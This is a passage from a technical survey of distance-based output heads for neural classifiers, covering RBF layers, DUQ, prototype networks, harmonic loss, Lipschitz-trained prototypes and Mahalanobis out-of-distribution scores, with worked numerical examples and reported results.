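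Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik called this ability "rejection by lack of data". A threshold on softmax confidence, by contrast, usually rejects only inputs that fit two classes equally well. Habib Zadeh and colleagues compared softmax and distance thresholds on a toy problem with three classes in a plane. Rejecting every point with a softmax confidence below 0.9 removed ambiguous areas but left large empty regions assigned to a class. A distance threshold on the same kind of hidden layer rejected the empty regions as well.

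Distance outputs disappeared from deep learning within a few years. Patrice Simard and colleagues replaced LeNet-5's head with a linear layer and a softmax, which was slightly more accurate and quicker to train. Habib Zadeh and colleagues blame the old design's difficulties mainly on the tanh units that produced its features. The tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out at both ends, where its gradient, the slope that training follows, is close to zero. LeCun's group stretched the tanh by a factor of 1.7159 so that the target values +1 and −1 fell where it bends most, before it flattens out. Such tricks worked on MNIST but were hard to transfer to other datasets. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) names unstable centroids as a second cause, besides saturating gradients.

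### The 2018 revival

Habib Zadeh and colleagues brought the distance head back with three changes. They used ReLUs instead of tanh units, gave each class its own way of measuring distance, and wrote a new loss. The output for class k is

D_k = ‖A_kᵀ z + b_k‖, with the entries either squared or in absolute value, and then summed

Training adjusts the matrix A_k and the vector b_k. With squared entries, D_k has the form of a squared Mahalanobis distance, except that gradient descent chooses the matrix instead of a covariance estimate. The loss for an example of class y is

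D_y + the sum over all other classes j of max(0, λ − D_j)

The first term pulls the example towards its own class, and the second pushes it away from every other class until it is at least λ away. The slope with respect to D_y is 1 at any distance, and the slope with respect to D_j is −1 until D_j reaches λ, so neither term has a flat part where training could stall too early.

LeNet-5's second loss lacks this property. With two classes and λ = 50, an example might have a distance output of 5 for its own class and 20 for the other. LeNet-5's loss is then 5 + log(exp(−50) + exp(−5) + exp(−20)), or about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which leaves training almost nothing to improve. The new loss for the same example is 5 + 30 = 35, so training continues to separate it from the other class and to tighten its own cluster, which makes a distance threshold more useful.

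The classifier rejects an input as belonging to none of the classes if the smallest D_k exceeds a threshold T. For a large margin λ, a smoothed version of the loss suggests setting T to about λ/2, halfway between the correct class's target of 0 and the margin for the wrong classes. At this setting, accuracy on MNIST was around 98%, with every rejected digit counted as an error.

Without rejection, the best deep-RBF network classified 99.23% of the MNIST test digits correctly, against 99.06% for the same two-layer convolutional network with a softmax, a difference of 17 digits out of 10,000. It needed the class-specific matrices and the absolute values to reach this accuracy. With plain squared distances to one centre per class, as in LeNet-5, accuracy was between 98.35% and 98.46% under the new losses and 97.18% under LeNet-5's loss. So by 2018 a distance head could match a linear one on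 an easy dataset, although its simplest form was still less accurate.

The same paper claims that rejection protects against adversarial inputs, but its evidence is mixed. The experiment used standard attacks to try to turn each of the first 100 MNIST test images into each of the nine other digits. A one-step attack succeeded for an average of 1.8 of the nine targets per image against the softmax network, and 0.79 against the deep-RBF network with a threshold that kept accuracy at 98%. But an attack that takes many small steps succeeded for 3.93 targets against the deep-RBF network and only 1.03 against the softmax network, although it had to change the images about 3.5 times as much to fool the deep-RBF network. Adding random noise to the training images lowered the 3.93 to 0.76, and also using a stricter threshold lowered it to 0.03 but reduced accuracy to 95%. The protection therefore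 came largely from noisy training and strict rejection, and 100 digits are too few to conclude much about images in general.

### How DUQ scores a class

In 2020, van Amersfoort and colleagues extended the approach to photographs with a method they named deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ). "Deterministic" means that the method runs one network once per input, whereas many rivals average the outputs of several networks or of several randomised runs. For class c, DUQ multiplies the feature vector z by a learned matrix W_c, compares the result with a centroid e_c that has n entries, and computes the kernel value

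K_c = exp( −m_c / (2σ²) ), where m_c = ‖W_c z − e_c‖² / n

The model predicts the class with the largest kernel value. That value is also the certainty score, and a value near 0 means that no class fits the input.

The quantity m_c is the mean squared deviation per entry. Dividing by n keeps the kernel values in a usable range when there are many features, without requiring a larger length scale. In the image experiments the length scale was 0.1, so K_c = exp(−50 m_c). A mean squared deviation of 0.01 gives a kernel value of 0.61, and one of 0.1 gives 0.007. Certainty therefore falls from moderate to almost zero as the typical deviation per entry grows from 0.1 to about 0.32.

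The matrix W_c lets each class ignore variation irrelevant to it. If shirts come in many patterns, the matrix for shirts can shrink the features that describe patterns, while the matrices for other classes can keep them. With a single shared distance, the feature extractor would have to discard the patterns, so no class could use them. van Amersfoort and colleagues intend the matrices to reduce feature collapse, the mapping of clearly different inputs to nearly the same feature vector.

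The matrices W_c also affect which feature vectors z count as far from the classes. DUQ's certainty approaches 0 only if W_c z moves far from e_c for every class c. If some W_c maps a direction in feature space to zero, z can move any distance in that direction without lowering that class's score.

### How training keeps the centroids stable

DUQ treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, like the one-against-all classifiers of Padhy and colleagues. The loss adds up one binary cross-entropy per class. For an example of class y, it is

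−log K_y − the sum over all other classes c of log(1 − K_c)

This choice of loss solves the problem of saturating gradients. A kernel value is almost flat far from its centroid, so a loss that depends on it directly, such as the squared error (1 − K_y)², gives almost no gradient to an example that starts out far from its class. Taking the logarithm undoes the exponential:

−log K_y = m_y / (2σ²)

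The loss for the correct class is thus a squared distance, and its slope with respect to m_y is 1/(2σ²) whether the example is close to its centroid or far away. With σ = 0.1, the slope is 50. The table below compares the slopes, ignoring their signs.

| Mean squared deviation | Kernel value | Correct class, −log K | Correct class, squared error | Wrong class, −log(1 − K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 50 | 24 | 77 |
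| 0.1 | 0.007 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 50 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The push away from a wrong class vanishes with distance (last column), but this is harmless because an example already far from that class doesn't need to move farther away.

The argument holds for the formula, but rounding can remove the benefit in a program. In 32-bit arithmetic, K_y rounds to exactly 0 once the mean squared deviation exceeds about 2, so a program that computes K_y before taking its logarithm has to take the logarithm of 0. Computing m_y / (2σ²) directly avoids this.

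Gradient descent does not move DUQ's centroids. Each one is a running average of the transformed feature vectors of its class. After every minibatch, the small group of examples that one training step uses, the method updates a count N_c and a sum S_c:

N_c ← γ N_c + (1 − γ) × (number of examples of class c in the minibatch)

S_c ← γ S_c + (1 − γ) × (sum of W_c z over those examples)

e_c = S_c / N_c

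The constant γ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999, so the average has a memory of roughly 100 to 1,000 minibatches, and one unusual minibatch hardly moves a centroid. If a minibatch contains no examples of the class, S_c and N_c shrink by the same factor and the centroid does not move. Once the network's weights stop changing, the centroid settles at the class mean, the point that minimises the total squared distance to the members of the class.

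Weight decay, a penalty on large weights in the network, prevents the centroids from drifting apart. The loss for the wrong classes falls with distance but never reaches 0, so training can always reduce it a little by spreading the clusters further apart, and the centroids follow. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report that the centroids kept moving outward with each minibatch until the researchers added the penalty. Large feature vectors require large weights, so the penalty limits how far the clusters can spread.

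The researchers had to choose the length scale σ separately, so they tried values up to 1 and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. They acknowledge that this value may not be the best for detecting OOD inputs. Their toy experiment with two crescent-shaped classes shows why, because σ did not affect accuracy but had to be between 0.05 and 0.5 to give a sensible map of uncertainty.

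### Results on FashionMNIST

The first image test used FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes, for training and the MNIST digits as OOD inputs. The feature extractor had three convolutional layers and produced 256 features. DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.843 for the same architecture with a softmax and 0.861 for a deep ensemble, which averaged the probabilities of five separately trained networks.

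The version with an AUROC of 0.955 included a gradient penalty, an extra loss term that keeps the kernel values sensitive to changes in the input. Without it, DUQ still reached 0.948. The difference is about as large as the spread between training runs, so on this pair of datasets the output head and its loss account for nearly all of the improvement over the softmax. The researchers set the strength of the penalty using a third dataset, pictures of letters, which gave DUQ some contact with OOD data, but the result without the penalty did not depend on that choice.

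In earlier work, a Mahalanobis score reached 0.942 and a likelihood ratio from a generative model, which learns the distribution of the images, reached 0.994. Van Amersfoort and colleagues took both figures from another group's paper, and the generative model was larger and took more computation to train, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the output head.

The network used batch normalisation, which rescales features using their mean and spread. The choice of data used to compute these values affects any test of this kind. During testing, the researchers kept the values from the FashionMNIST training set. If the network had computed them from a batch containing only digits, the whole batch would have stood out, making the task artificially easy.

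The new head did not lower accuracy on FashionMNIST, where DUQ without the gradient penalty and the softmax network both averaged 92.4% over five training runs. Matching softmax accuracy was the main advance over earlier RBF layers, since a detector that lowers accuracy is hard to justify for everyday use.

A further experiment was closer to how an application would use the score. The researchers mixed the two test sets, rejected the most uncertain inputs first, and measured accuracy on the rest, counting every accepted digit as an error. DUQ did better than the ensemble, even though the ensemble was more accurate on the clothing alone, at 93.6%.

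The researchers also measured speed with a larger network, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One pass through the training data took 21 seconds with a softmax, 27 seconds with DUQ, and 103 seconds with DUQ and the gradient penalty. An ensemble of five softmax networks took 105 seconds, so DUQ with the penalty took about as long to train as the ensemble. On new inputs, DUQ was about 25% slower than a single softmax network and about four times as fast as the ensemble.

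### Ambiguous inputs

DUQ summarises its uncertainty in one number, the largest kernel value. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) object that this number doesn't distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. A digit that could be a 3 or an 8 should have a feature vector somewhere between the two centroids. Because kernel values fall so quickly with distance, its largest kernel value will be low, as it would be for an input that resembles nothing in the training data.

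The size of the problem depends on how far apart the centroids are. Suppose two classes share the same matrix W, σ is 0.1, and the mean squared difference between their centroids is 1. The midpoint has a mean squared deviation of 0.25 from each centroid, so both kernel values are about 4 × 10⁻⁶. A threshold low enough to accept an input there would also accept many OOD inputs.

van Amersfoort and colleagues had already given a reply in 2020. Training can place the centroids of easily confused classes close together, and it has a reason to do so, because an ambiguous training example between two distant centroids incurs a large loss. In their test, with two overlapping Gaussian classes, DUQ learned to be less certain in the region of overlap while still covering it.

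The loss supports this reply. If an ambiguous input is labelled 3 half of the time and 8 the other half, its expected loss is smallest when both kernel values are 0.5. With σ = 0.1, that requires a mean squared deviation of about 0.014 from each centroid. If the two classes share a matrix, the mean squared distance between their centroids can then be at most 0.055. Centroids this close raise the loss on clear examples only slightly, since a 3 exactly on its own centroid would still score only 0.06 for the class 8. But the centroids will move this close only if ambiguous examples are common enough in the training data to outweigh that increase.

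Even then, the largest kernel value does not distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. An ambiguous digit with scores of 0.5 and 0.5 gets the same certainty as an OOD input with scores of 0.5 and 0. The full set of kernel values differs between these inputs, but DUQ reports only the largest, and van Amersfoort and colleagues say they have no formal way to separate the two kinds.

This matters in an active learning experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues, in which a network repeatedly picks the unlabelled examples that a person should label next. Ambiguous examples are a poor choice because their labels teach the network little. The pool held about 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The network began with 20 labelled digits and picked five more at each step. DUQ did significantly worse than the researchers' own method, which fits one Gaussian per class to the features of a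 trained softmax network. That method reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels.

### Later tests and larger numbers of classes

A recent benchmark found DUQ more useful for active learning. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods. They started with 1,000 labelled images and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. Ensemble-based methods were the most accurate over the whole labelling budget. DUQ came close to them with a single network, using a length scale of 0.1 and the other settings from 2020.

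The two results are compatible, since CIFAR-10 contains few ambiguous images. On such data, an image far from every centroid is probably one the network has not yet learned, and labelling it is worthwhile. Hofman and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions from a single dataset, because the ranking of methods changed considerably between their image and tabular data. Their active-learning result does not carry over to OOD detection either. DUQ had a lower AUROC than an ordinary softmax on all three OOD sets when Mukhoti and colleagues re-ran it on CIFAR-10 with a larger network.

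DUQ may not train with 100 classes. Mukhoti and colleagues left it out of their CIFAR-100 comparison because its one-against-all loss did not converge. They do not give a cause, and other settings might work. But the original DUQ experiments used at most ten classes, so they do not show that it can train with more.

One possible cause is the loss, which pulls each example towards one centroid and pushes it away from all the others. Early in training, when the network cannot yet distinguish the classes, an example's kernel values are roughly equal. The pull and the pushes then balance at a kernel value of 1 divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for ten classes and 0.01 for 100. With more classes, training therefore has to start with every example farther from its own centroid.

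The size of the head is a problem even when training converges. In the CIFAR-10 network, z and the centroids have 512 entries each, so every class needs a 512 × 512 matrix, which has 262,144 weights. Ten classes need 2.6 million weights, where a linear layer needs about 5,000. The matrices would hold 26 million weights for 100 classes, more than twice as many as the ResNet-18 beneath them, and 262 million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

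## Prototype classifiers trained with a normalised distance loss

A head that stores only one prototype per class avoids DUQ's large matrices. With 512 features and 1,000 classes, it has 512,000 weights, as many as a linear layer without biases. Such heads usually convert distances into class probabilities that sum to one, and are trained with the same loss as a linear classifier, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class y.

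### Prototypes averaged from a few examples

Snell and colleagues designed prototypical networks for tasks whose classes change every time, so the head cannot keep a fixed set of weights. Each training step, called an episode, imitates one such task:

1. Pick some classes at random from the training set.
2. From each class, pick a few support examples and some separate query examples.
3. Run them all through the feature extractor, and average the support feature vectors of each class to get its prototype.
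4. Classify each query by a softmax over negative squared distances to the prototypes, and adjust the feature extractor to lower the loss.

For a query of class y, the loss is

d_y² + log( exp(−d_1²) + … + exp(−d_K²) )

This is LeNet-5's second loss without the constant exp(−λ), the term that stood for "none of these". For example, if there is one feature, and class A has support examples at 0.8 and 1.2 while class B has them at −1.5 and −0.5, the prototypes are the class means, 1 and −1. A query of class A at 0.5 has squared distances of 0.25 and 2.25 from them, so class A gets a probability of 88.1% and the loss is 0.127. The head has no weights of its own, so training changes only the feature extractor, and the gradient reaches it through the support examples as well as the query.

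One test used miniImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 64 classes used for training and 20 others for testing. Choosing among five new classes, the network was right 49.4% of the time with one example per class and 68.2% with five examples. The best earlier methods in the comparison had reached 43.6% and 60.6%. Training on episodes with 20 classes gave better results than training on episodes with five, although the test always had five. Snell and colleagues suggest that the harder task forces the network to make finer distinctions.

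Squared distance also did much better than cosine distance. The proposed explanation is that the mean of a set of points minimises the total squared distance to them but not the total cosine distance, so an average is a natural prototype only for squared distance.

Every test image belonged to one of the candidate classes, so the results show how well the network chooses among new classes, but not whether it would detect an image that belongs to none of them.

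### Convolutional prototype learning

In 2018, Hong-Ming Yang and colleagues applied the same softmax to ordinary classification with a fixed set of classes. Their method, convolutional prototype learning, trains the prototypes by gradient descent together with the feature extractor. It also adds a second term to the loss, which with one prototype per class is

−log p_y + λ d_y²

The constant λ sets how strongly the second term pulls each feature vector towards the prototype of its class. The pull is necessary because a softmax over squared distances does not by itself keep an example near its prototype. With prototypes fixed at −1 and +1 and logits of −d²/2, the first term for an example of the +1 class falls from 0.127 at the prototype to 0.00005 at z = 5. The total loss is smallest at z = 1.49 when λ = 0.1 and at z = 1.10 when λ = 1.

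This matters because the method can also reject an input, which it does when even the nearest prototype is farther away than a threshold. Without the pull, members of the +1 class could sit at z = 5 while adding almost nothing to the loss, and a threshold that accepted them would have to be at least 4. It would then accept everything between −5 and 5, including a wide region with no training examples. The pull gathers the class around its prototype, so a much smaller threshold is enough. But very tight clusters can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect if the feature extractor produces them by discarding the differences that set those inputs apart.

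The pull does not stop the prototypes from moving apart. If the prototypes are at −a and +a and every example is on its prototype, the second term is zero and the first is log(1 + exp(−2a²)), which falls towards zero as a grows. As in DUQ, something else, such as weight decay, has to limit the size of the feature space.

### A scale for training only

The isotropy maximisation loss uses unsquared distances. During training, the logit of class k is −s·d_k, where s is a constant well above 1. At test time the classifier drops the constant and uses −d_k.

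Suppose an input is closer to its own prototype than to each of nine others by a distance of 1. With s = 10, the classifier's confidence in the correct class is 99.96%, so the training loss is almost zero and further training does little to push the prototypes apart. Without the constant, the same distances give a confidence of 23.2%. The predicted class is the same in both cases because the constant does not change the order of the distances.

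In *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses*, Macêdo (2022) justifies this by the principle of maximum entropy, which favours the most evenly spread probabilities that fit what is known. Entropy measures that spread and is highest when all classes are equally likely. A classifier trained with the constant and tested without it is accurate, but its outputs have high entropy, which serves as the suspicion score.

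Removing the constant is arithmetically the same as temperature scaling with T = s. With two classes this cannot change the AUROC, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two distances, and dividing every gap by the same number keeps the inputs in the same order. With more classes the order can change. Suppose there are three classes and two inputs. For the first input, the other two prototypes are each 0.6 farther away than the nearest one. For the second, they are 0.5 and 5 farther away. With s = 10 the confidences are 99.5% and 99.3%, so the first input ranks slightly higher. Without the constant they are 47.7% and 62.0%, and the second ranks higher. When s is high, confidence depends almost entirely on the closest rival class, while a lower s gives the more distant classes more influence.

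In 2022, Macêdo claimed state-of-the-art OOD detection without a loss of accuracy or slower predictions. He treats comparisons with methods that train on outlier images as unfair and reports them separately. The first version of his method used entropy as the detection score, the second used the smallest distance to a prototype, and the third combined entropy with the largest and the average logit. The two later scores thus use information that normalising over the classes removes.

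### Harmonic loss

The harmonic loss of Baek and colleagues is −log p_y with inverse-power probabilities. For an example of class y and an exponent n, it works out as

log( 1 + the sum over all other classes j of (d_y / d_j)ⁿ )

The loss depends only on ratios of distances, so the network can't reduce it by scaling up its feature space. The loss is exactly zero when the example lies on its class's prototype (d_y = 0) and no other prototype is at the same point.

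Cross-entropy with a linear head has no such end point. One of the paper's toy problems has two classes with a single example each, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If the weight vectors are a(1, 1) and −a(1, 1), the gap between the logits is 4a and the loss is log(1 + exp(−4a)). The loss is 0.018 for a = 1 and 0.0003 for a = 2, but it never reaches zero, so training keeps lengthening the weight vectors. Under the harmonic loss, the prototypes converge to the two examples.

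Real classes contain many different feature vectors, which cannot all lie on one prototype. Miller-Golub and colleagues argue that the best prototypes are finite in this case too, provided that every example can be closer to its own prototype than to any other. Their proof rescales the features and prototypes together, but a more direct argument works for fixed features. If one prototype moves to infinity while others remain finite, the probability of its class tends to zero even for that class's own examples, and their loss becomes infinite. If all the prototypes move to infinity together, the probabilities no longer depend on the input. In both cases, the loss is no lower than with a reasonable set of prototypes at finite distances.

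The exponent n decides how tightly the loss gathers a class. With ten classes whose other nine prototypes are all equally far from an example, a confidence of 99% requires

9 (d_y / d_j)ⁿ ≈ 0.01

For n = 1, the example has to be about 900 times closer to its own prototype than to the others. For n = 28, the value Baek and colleagues use in their language model, d_y only has to be 78% of d_j. With a large exponent, training can therefore bring the loss close to zero while the examples are still spread widely around their prototype, and the finite optimum has less influence on where they end up.

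### What the harmonic loss improved

Baek and colleagues focus mainly on interpretability and on grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. They compared small networks with linear and harmonic heads on five artificial tasks, such as adding two numbers modulo 31 or finding a relative in a family tree. The harmonic networks needed about as much training data as the standard ones, or less, and showed less grokking overall. In one task, the network sees three points on a 5 × 5 grid and has to find the fourth corner of a parallelogram. The harmonic networks almost always arranged their learned vectors in a flat grid, with two directions accounting for all the variation. But on modular addition, the harmonic transformer learned the expected circular arrangement only about as often as the standard one.

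The MNIST models had no feature extractor, so the head worked directly on the 784 pixel values and each prototype was itself an image. Test accuracy was 92.49% with the harmonic loss and 92.50% with cross-entropy, a difference of one test image in 10,000. The harmonic prototypes looked like the digits they represented, and most of their weights at the edge of the image were almost exactly zero.

The largest experiment used a small version of GPT-2, with 128 million parameters, trained for 10,000 steps. The validation loss was 3.146 with the harmonic head and 3.159 with the linear one, which correspond to perplexities (the exponential of the loss) of 23.2 and 23.5. But the harmonic run had a learning rate ten times as high and a warm-up half as long, so the small gain cannot be credited to the head alone. The word vectors differed more clearly. In all twelve sets of related word pairs, such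 as "jump" and "jumped", the vectors of two pairs came closer to forming a parallelogram in the harmonic model than in the linear one.

### Other distances in the same loss

Miller-Golub and colleagues replaced the Euclidean distance in the harmonic loss with other distances, including cosine, Manhattan (the sum of the absolute differences in each feature) and Mahalanobis. They trained four kinds of vision network on five image datasets, as well as several language models with up to about two billion parameters.

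The results on CIFAR-100 depend heavily on the network. The table gives test accuracy in percent for ResNet-50, a large convolutional network, and PVT, a small vision transformer. Focal loss, included for comparison, keeps the linear head and gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well.

| Head and loss | ResNet-50 | PVT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, cross-entropy | 70.1 | 39.9 |
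| Linear, focal loss | 73.5 | 40.2 |
| Harmonic, ordinary distance | 70.5 | 28.6 |
| Harmonic, cosine distance | 73.8 | Not among the eight best |

On the ResNet-50, cosine distance gained 3.8 points over the linear head with cross-entropy, but focal loss gained 3.4 without any prototypes. On PVT, ordinary distance lost 11.3 points, perhaps partly because of the exponent n. Miller-Golub and colleagues set n to 1 for all distances, whereas the square-root rule of Baek and colleagues would give about 16 for PVT's 256 features. With 100 classes and n = 1, an example has to be about 99 times closer to its own prototype than to the others to reach even 50% confidence.

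Across 16 combinations of dataset and network, no alternative was significantly more accurate than ordinary distance. The better of the two cosine versions had a median gain of 0.16 points, which could easily be due to chance. The standard Mahalanobis version had a median loss of 65 points, although two other ways of handling the covariance matrix came within 1.5 points of ordinary distance. Cosine distance therefore consistently improves accuracy for some networks, but not in general as the abstract states.

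In the language models, cosine distance gave steadier gradients and competitive perplexity on BERT and GPT, but no distance was satisfactory on a Qwen2-style model. On that model, Euclidean distance had the steadiest gradients and Minkowski distance with p = 2 had the best perplexity. These are the same distance by definition, so any difference between their results must come from the implementation or from chance variation between runs. Smaller differences between other distances deserve the same caution.

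It is also unclear which scoring rule some of these experiments used. The main text gives the inverse-power formula, but the appendix describes heads that feed negative distances into a softmax, as the isotropy maximisation loss does. The difference matters because, with ordinary distance, only the inverse-power formula makes confidence fall to 1/K far from the prototypes.

Neither Baek and colleagues nor Miller-Golub and colleagues evaluated OOD detection. The harmonic head's formula makes it less confident as feature vectors get farther from the prototypes, but these experiments do not show whether unfamiliar inputs produce feature vectors far enough away for this to matter.

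### Lipschitz training

Distances to prototypes can also show how far a feature vector z can move before the prediction changes. If z is at distance 1 from its own prototype and 3 from the nearest wrong one, it can move by anything less than 1 in any direction without changing class. In general, this margin is half the difference between the two distances. The margin applies only to z, though, and a feature extractor can turn a tiny change in the image into a large movement of z.

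Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, address this by limiting how far the feature extractor stretches distances. If it stretches them by at most a factor L around an input, a margin of ε in feature space guarantees that no change smaller than ε/L in the input can alter the prediction. During training, they add random noise to every image x to get a neighbour x′, and penalise the network by

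max( 0, ‖z − z′‖² − L² ‖x − x′‖² )

where z and z′ are the two feature vectors. This costs one extra pass through the network, far less than adversarial training, which has to search for a harmful change to each image.

They trained a small convolutional network with a linear head, with or without the penalty. They then froze it and compared three heads on the same features: the original linear head, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which fits the boundary with the widest margin, and generalised learning vector quantisation (GLVQ), with one learned prototype per class. The GLVQ loss compares the distance to the correct prototype with the distance to the nearest wrong one. The prototypes are images that the frozen network maps into feature space, so a person can look at them.

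| Head | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2 | 79.0 | 73.2 |
| SVM | 98.3 | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| GLVQ | 97.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| Linear, with penalty | 98.4 | 76.3 | 65.2 |
| SVM, with penalty | 98.5 | 76.8 | 68.4 |
| GLVQ, with penalty | 98.1 | 76.5 | 67.2 |

The table gives accuracy in percent on unaltered images. Imagenette is a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. The penalty barely reduced accuracy on MNIST but reduced it by about nine percentage points with GLVQ on Imagenette.

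The clearest gain in robustness came on MNIST. Under an attack that takes many small steps and can change each pixel by up to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, GLVQ with the penalty still classified 52.9% of the digits correctly, while every model trained without the penalty was close to zero. A second attack looked for the smallest change that alters the prediction. On MNIST, the penalty raised the average size of that change from 1.57 to 2.93 for GLVQ and from 0.91 to 1.79 for the two linear heads. On CIFAR-10, the average for GLVQ was 0.194 with or without the penalty. On Imagenette, the many-step attack did less damage to the SVM than to GLVQ when both were trained with the penalty.

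These results are empirical and come with no guarantee. At the end of training, the network still exceeded the permitted stretch on 25% of the sampled pairs for MNIST and 95% for CIFAR-10. A stronger penalty reduced the violations but could also reduce accuracy, which fell from 76% to 31% on Imagenette when the penalty's weight was raised from 1 to 100. The attacks used cross-entropy against the linear heads and the GLVQ loss against the prototypes, so part of the prototypes' advantage may reflect a less effective attack. Khan and colleagues recommend a test with a stronger set of attacks.

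The experiments concern small changes to familiar images. A limit on stretching does not stop the network from mapping a very different image onto a prototype, so the robustness figures do not apply to OOD detection.

### Does an equivalent head learn anything different?

Prototypical networks, convolutional prototype learning with one prototype per class, and GLVQ as Khan and colleagues use it all produce the same kind of decision boundary as a linear head, so it is fair to ask what the prototypes add.

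Heads that can represent the same boundaries may still learn different ones. In the Imagenette results without the penalty, all three heads classify the same features with linear boundaries, yet their accuracies range from 73.2% to 78.1%. The SVM, which has no prototypes, is the most accurate, so how a head is fitted matters here at least as much as whether it uses distances. Linear heads also have margins. The distance from z to the boundary between classes j and k is the gap between their logits divided by the length of w_j − w_k, and the ε/L argument applies to it unchanged. For a similar reason, Khan and colleagues expected the SVM and GLVQ to benefit equally from the penalty, and they do not explain the difference.

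Unbalanced training data are a more specific reason to use prototypes. Suppose a linear classifier without biases has the weight vector (1, 0) for a common class and (0, 1) for a rare class. An input at (1, 2) has logits of 1 and 2, so it is assigned to the rare class. If training on many more examples of the common class lengthens its weight vector to (3, 0), the logits become 3 and 2, and the input is assigned to the common class. With prototypes at (3, 0) and (0, 1), the squared distances are 8 and 2, so the input stays with the rare class. Sharma and colleagues attribute the benefit of prototypes for long-tailed recognition, where a few classes supply most of the training examples, to the lower bias that comes with a longer prototype.

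Prototypical networks depend on the same coupling between weights and bias. A linear head has no weights or bias for a class absent from training, and would need further training to get them. A prototype supplies both from the average of a few feature vectors, without gradient descent.

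## Mahalanobis scores fitted to a trained network

Class averages can also serve as centroids for a network that already has an ordinary linear head. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) fits a distance score to the features of such a trained network without retraining it. The linear head still determines the class, and the distance score only determines whether the input is treated as familiar. The method requires the network's features and its training data.

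### Fitting the score

Fitting takes one pass through the training data:

1. Compute the feature vector of every training example, and average the vectors of each class k to get its mean c_k.
2. Subtract from every feature vector the mean of its own class.
3. Compute one covariance matrix Σ from all these differences together.

The result is a tied covariance:

Σ = (1/N) × the sum over all N training examples of (z_i − c_y)(z_i − c_y)ᵀ

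where y is the class of example i. For a new input with feature vector z, the suspicion score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

M(x) = the smallest value, over all classes k, of (z − c_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − c_k)

Because the fitted Gaussians share a covariance, the nearest class also has the highest density. The score doesn't use Bayes' rule, so it keeps growing as z moves away from every class.

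In a two-dimensional example, a class has its mean at (0, 0), and its two features each have a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. Its members form a narrow band along the diagonal where the two features are equal. The variance is 1.9 along this diagonal and 0.1 across it. Point A, at (2, 2), is on the diagonal, and point B, at (1, −1), is off it.

| Point | Squared Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
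|---|---|---|
| A (2, 2) | 8 | 8 / 1.9 = 4.2 |
| B (1, −1) | 2 | 2 / 0.1 = 20 |

A is farther from the class mean than B in Euclidean distance, but B is farther in Mahalanobis distance. Each feature of B is only one standard deviation from the mean, but the combination hardly ever occurs. If the class is Gaussian, about one member in eight has a Mahalanobis distance at least as large as A's, and about one in 22,000 has one at least as large as B's.

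### Does a softmax network have Gaussian features?

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian fit by noting that Gaussian discriminant analysis with a tied covariance amounts to a linear head with a softmax. They infer that the features of a trained softmax network might also follow such Gaussians. *CAFA* (2022), a method for adapting a classifier to new data at test time, repeats the inference.

The implication only holds in the other direction. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out that Gaussians with a shared covariance are sufficient for a linear boundary, but that other distributions can produce one too. For example, suppose a single non-negative feature z, like the output of a ReLU, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 in one class and mean 2 in the other, and the classes are equally common. The log ratio of the class probabilities is then z/2 − log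 2, which is linear in z, so a linear head with a softmax can match the class probabilities exactly, even though neither class is Gaussian and their variances are 1 and 4.

More generally, multiplying every class density by the same positive function of z, then rescaling each to integrate to 1, changes the ratios between classes only by constants, which the biases absorb. A perfect softmax fit therefore doesn't determine how common a given feature vector is, which is what an OOD score has to measure.

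For experimental support, Lee and colleagues assigned test images to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance. This was about as accurate as the softmax for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The result shows that the class means are in sensible places, but clusters of almost any shape would give similar accuracy if they were far enough apart.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the tied covariance implausible. A linear head compares z with its weight vectors through dot products, so its decision depends largely on angle. The feature vectors of each class spread outward from the origin in a different direction, so the classes do not share a covariance matrix. In an MNIST network with two features, the ellipses of the fitted Gaussians visibly fail to match the classes.

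The features of models trained for a goal other than classification may not form clusters at all. *ReMaD* (2026), which adapts the score to large pretrained models without further training, notes that assuming clusters depends on the model having been trained as a classifier. Recent papers, including *MahaVar* (2026) and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), still define the score using Gaussian classes with a tied covariance. The latter also covers a variant that first rescales every feature vector to length 1.

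### Changing the input and combining layers

The full 2018 method adds two steps to the plain score. One of them alters the input slightly before scoring it:

1. Find the class whose mean is nearest to the input's feature vector.
2. Compute how the squared distance to that mean, d², changes with each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers the distance.
4. Run the altered image through the network and score that instead.

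In symbols, the altered input is x − ε sign(∇d²), where ∇d² is the gradient with respect to the pixels.

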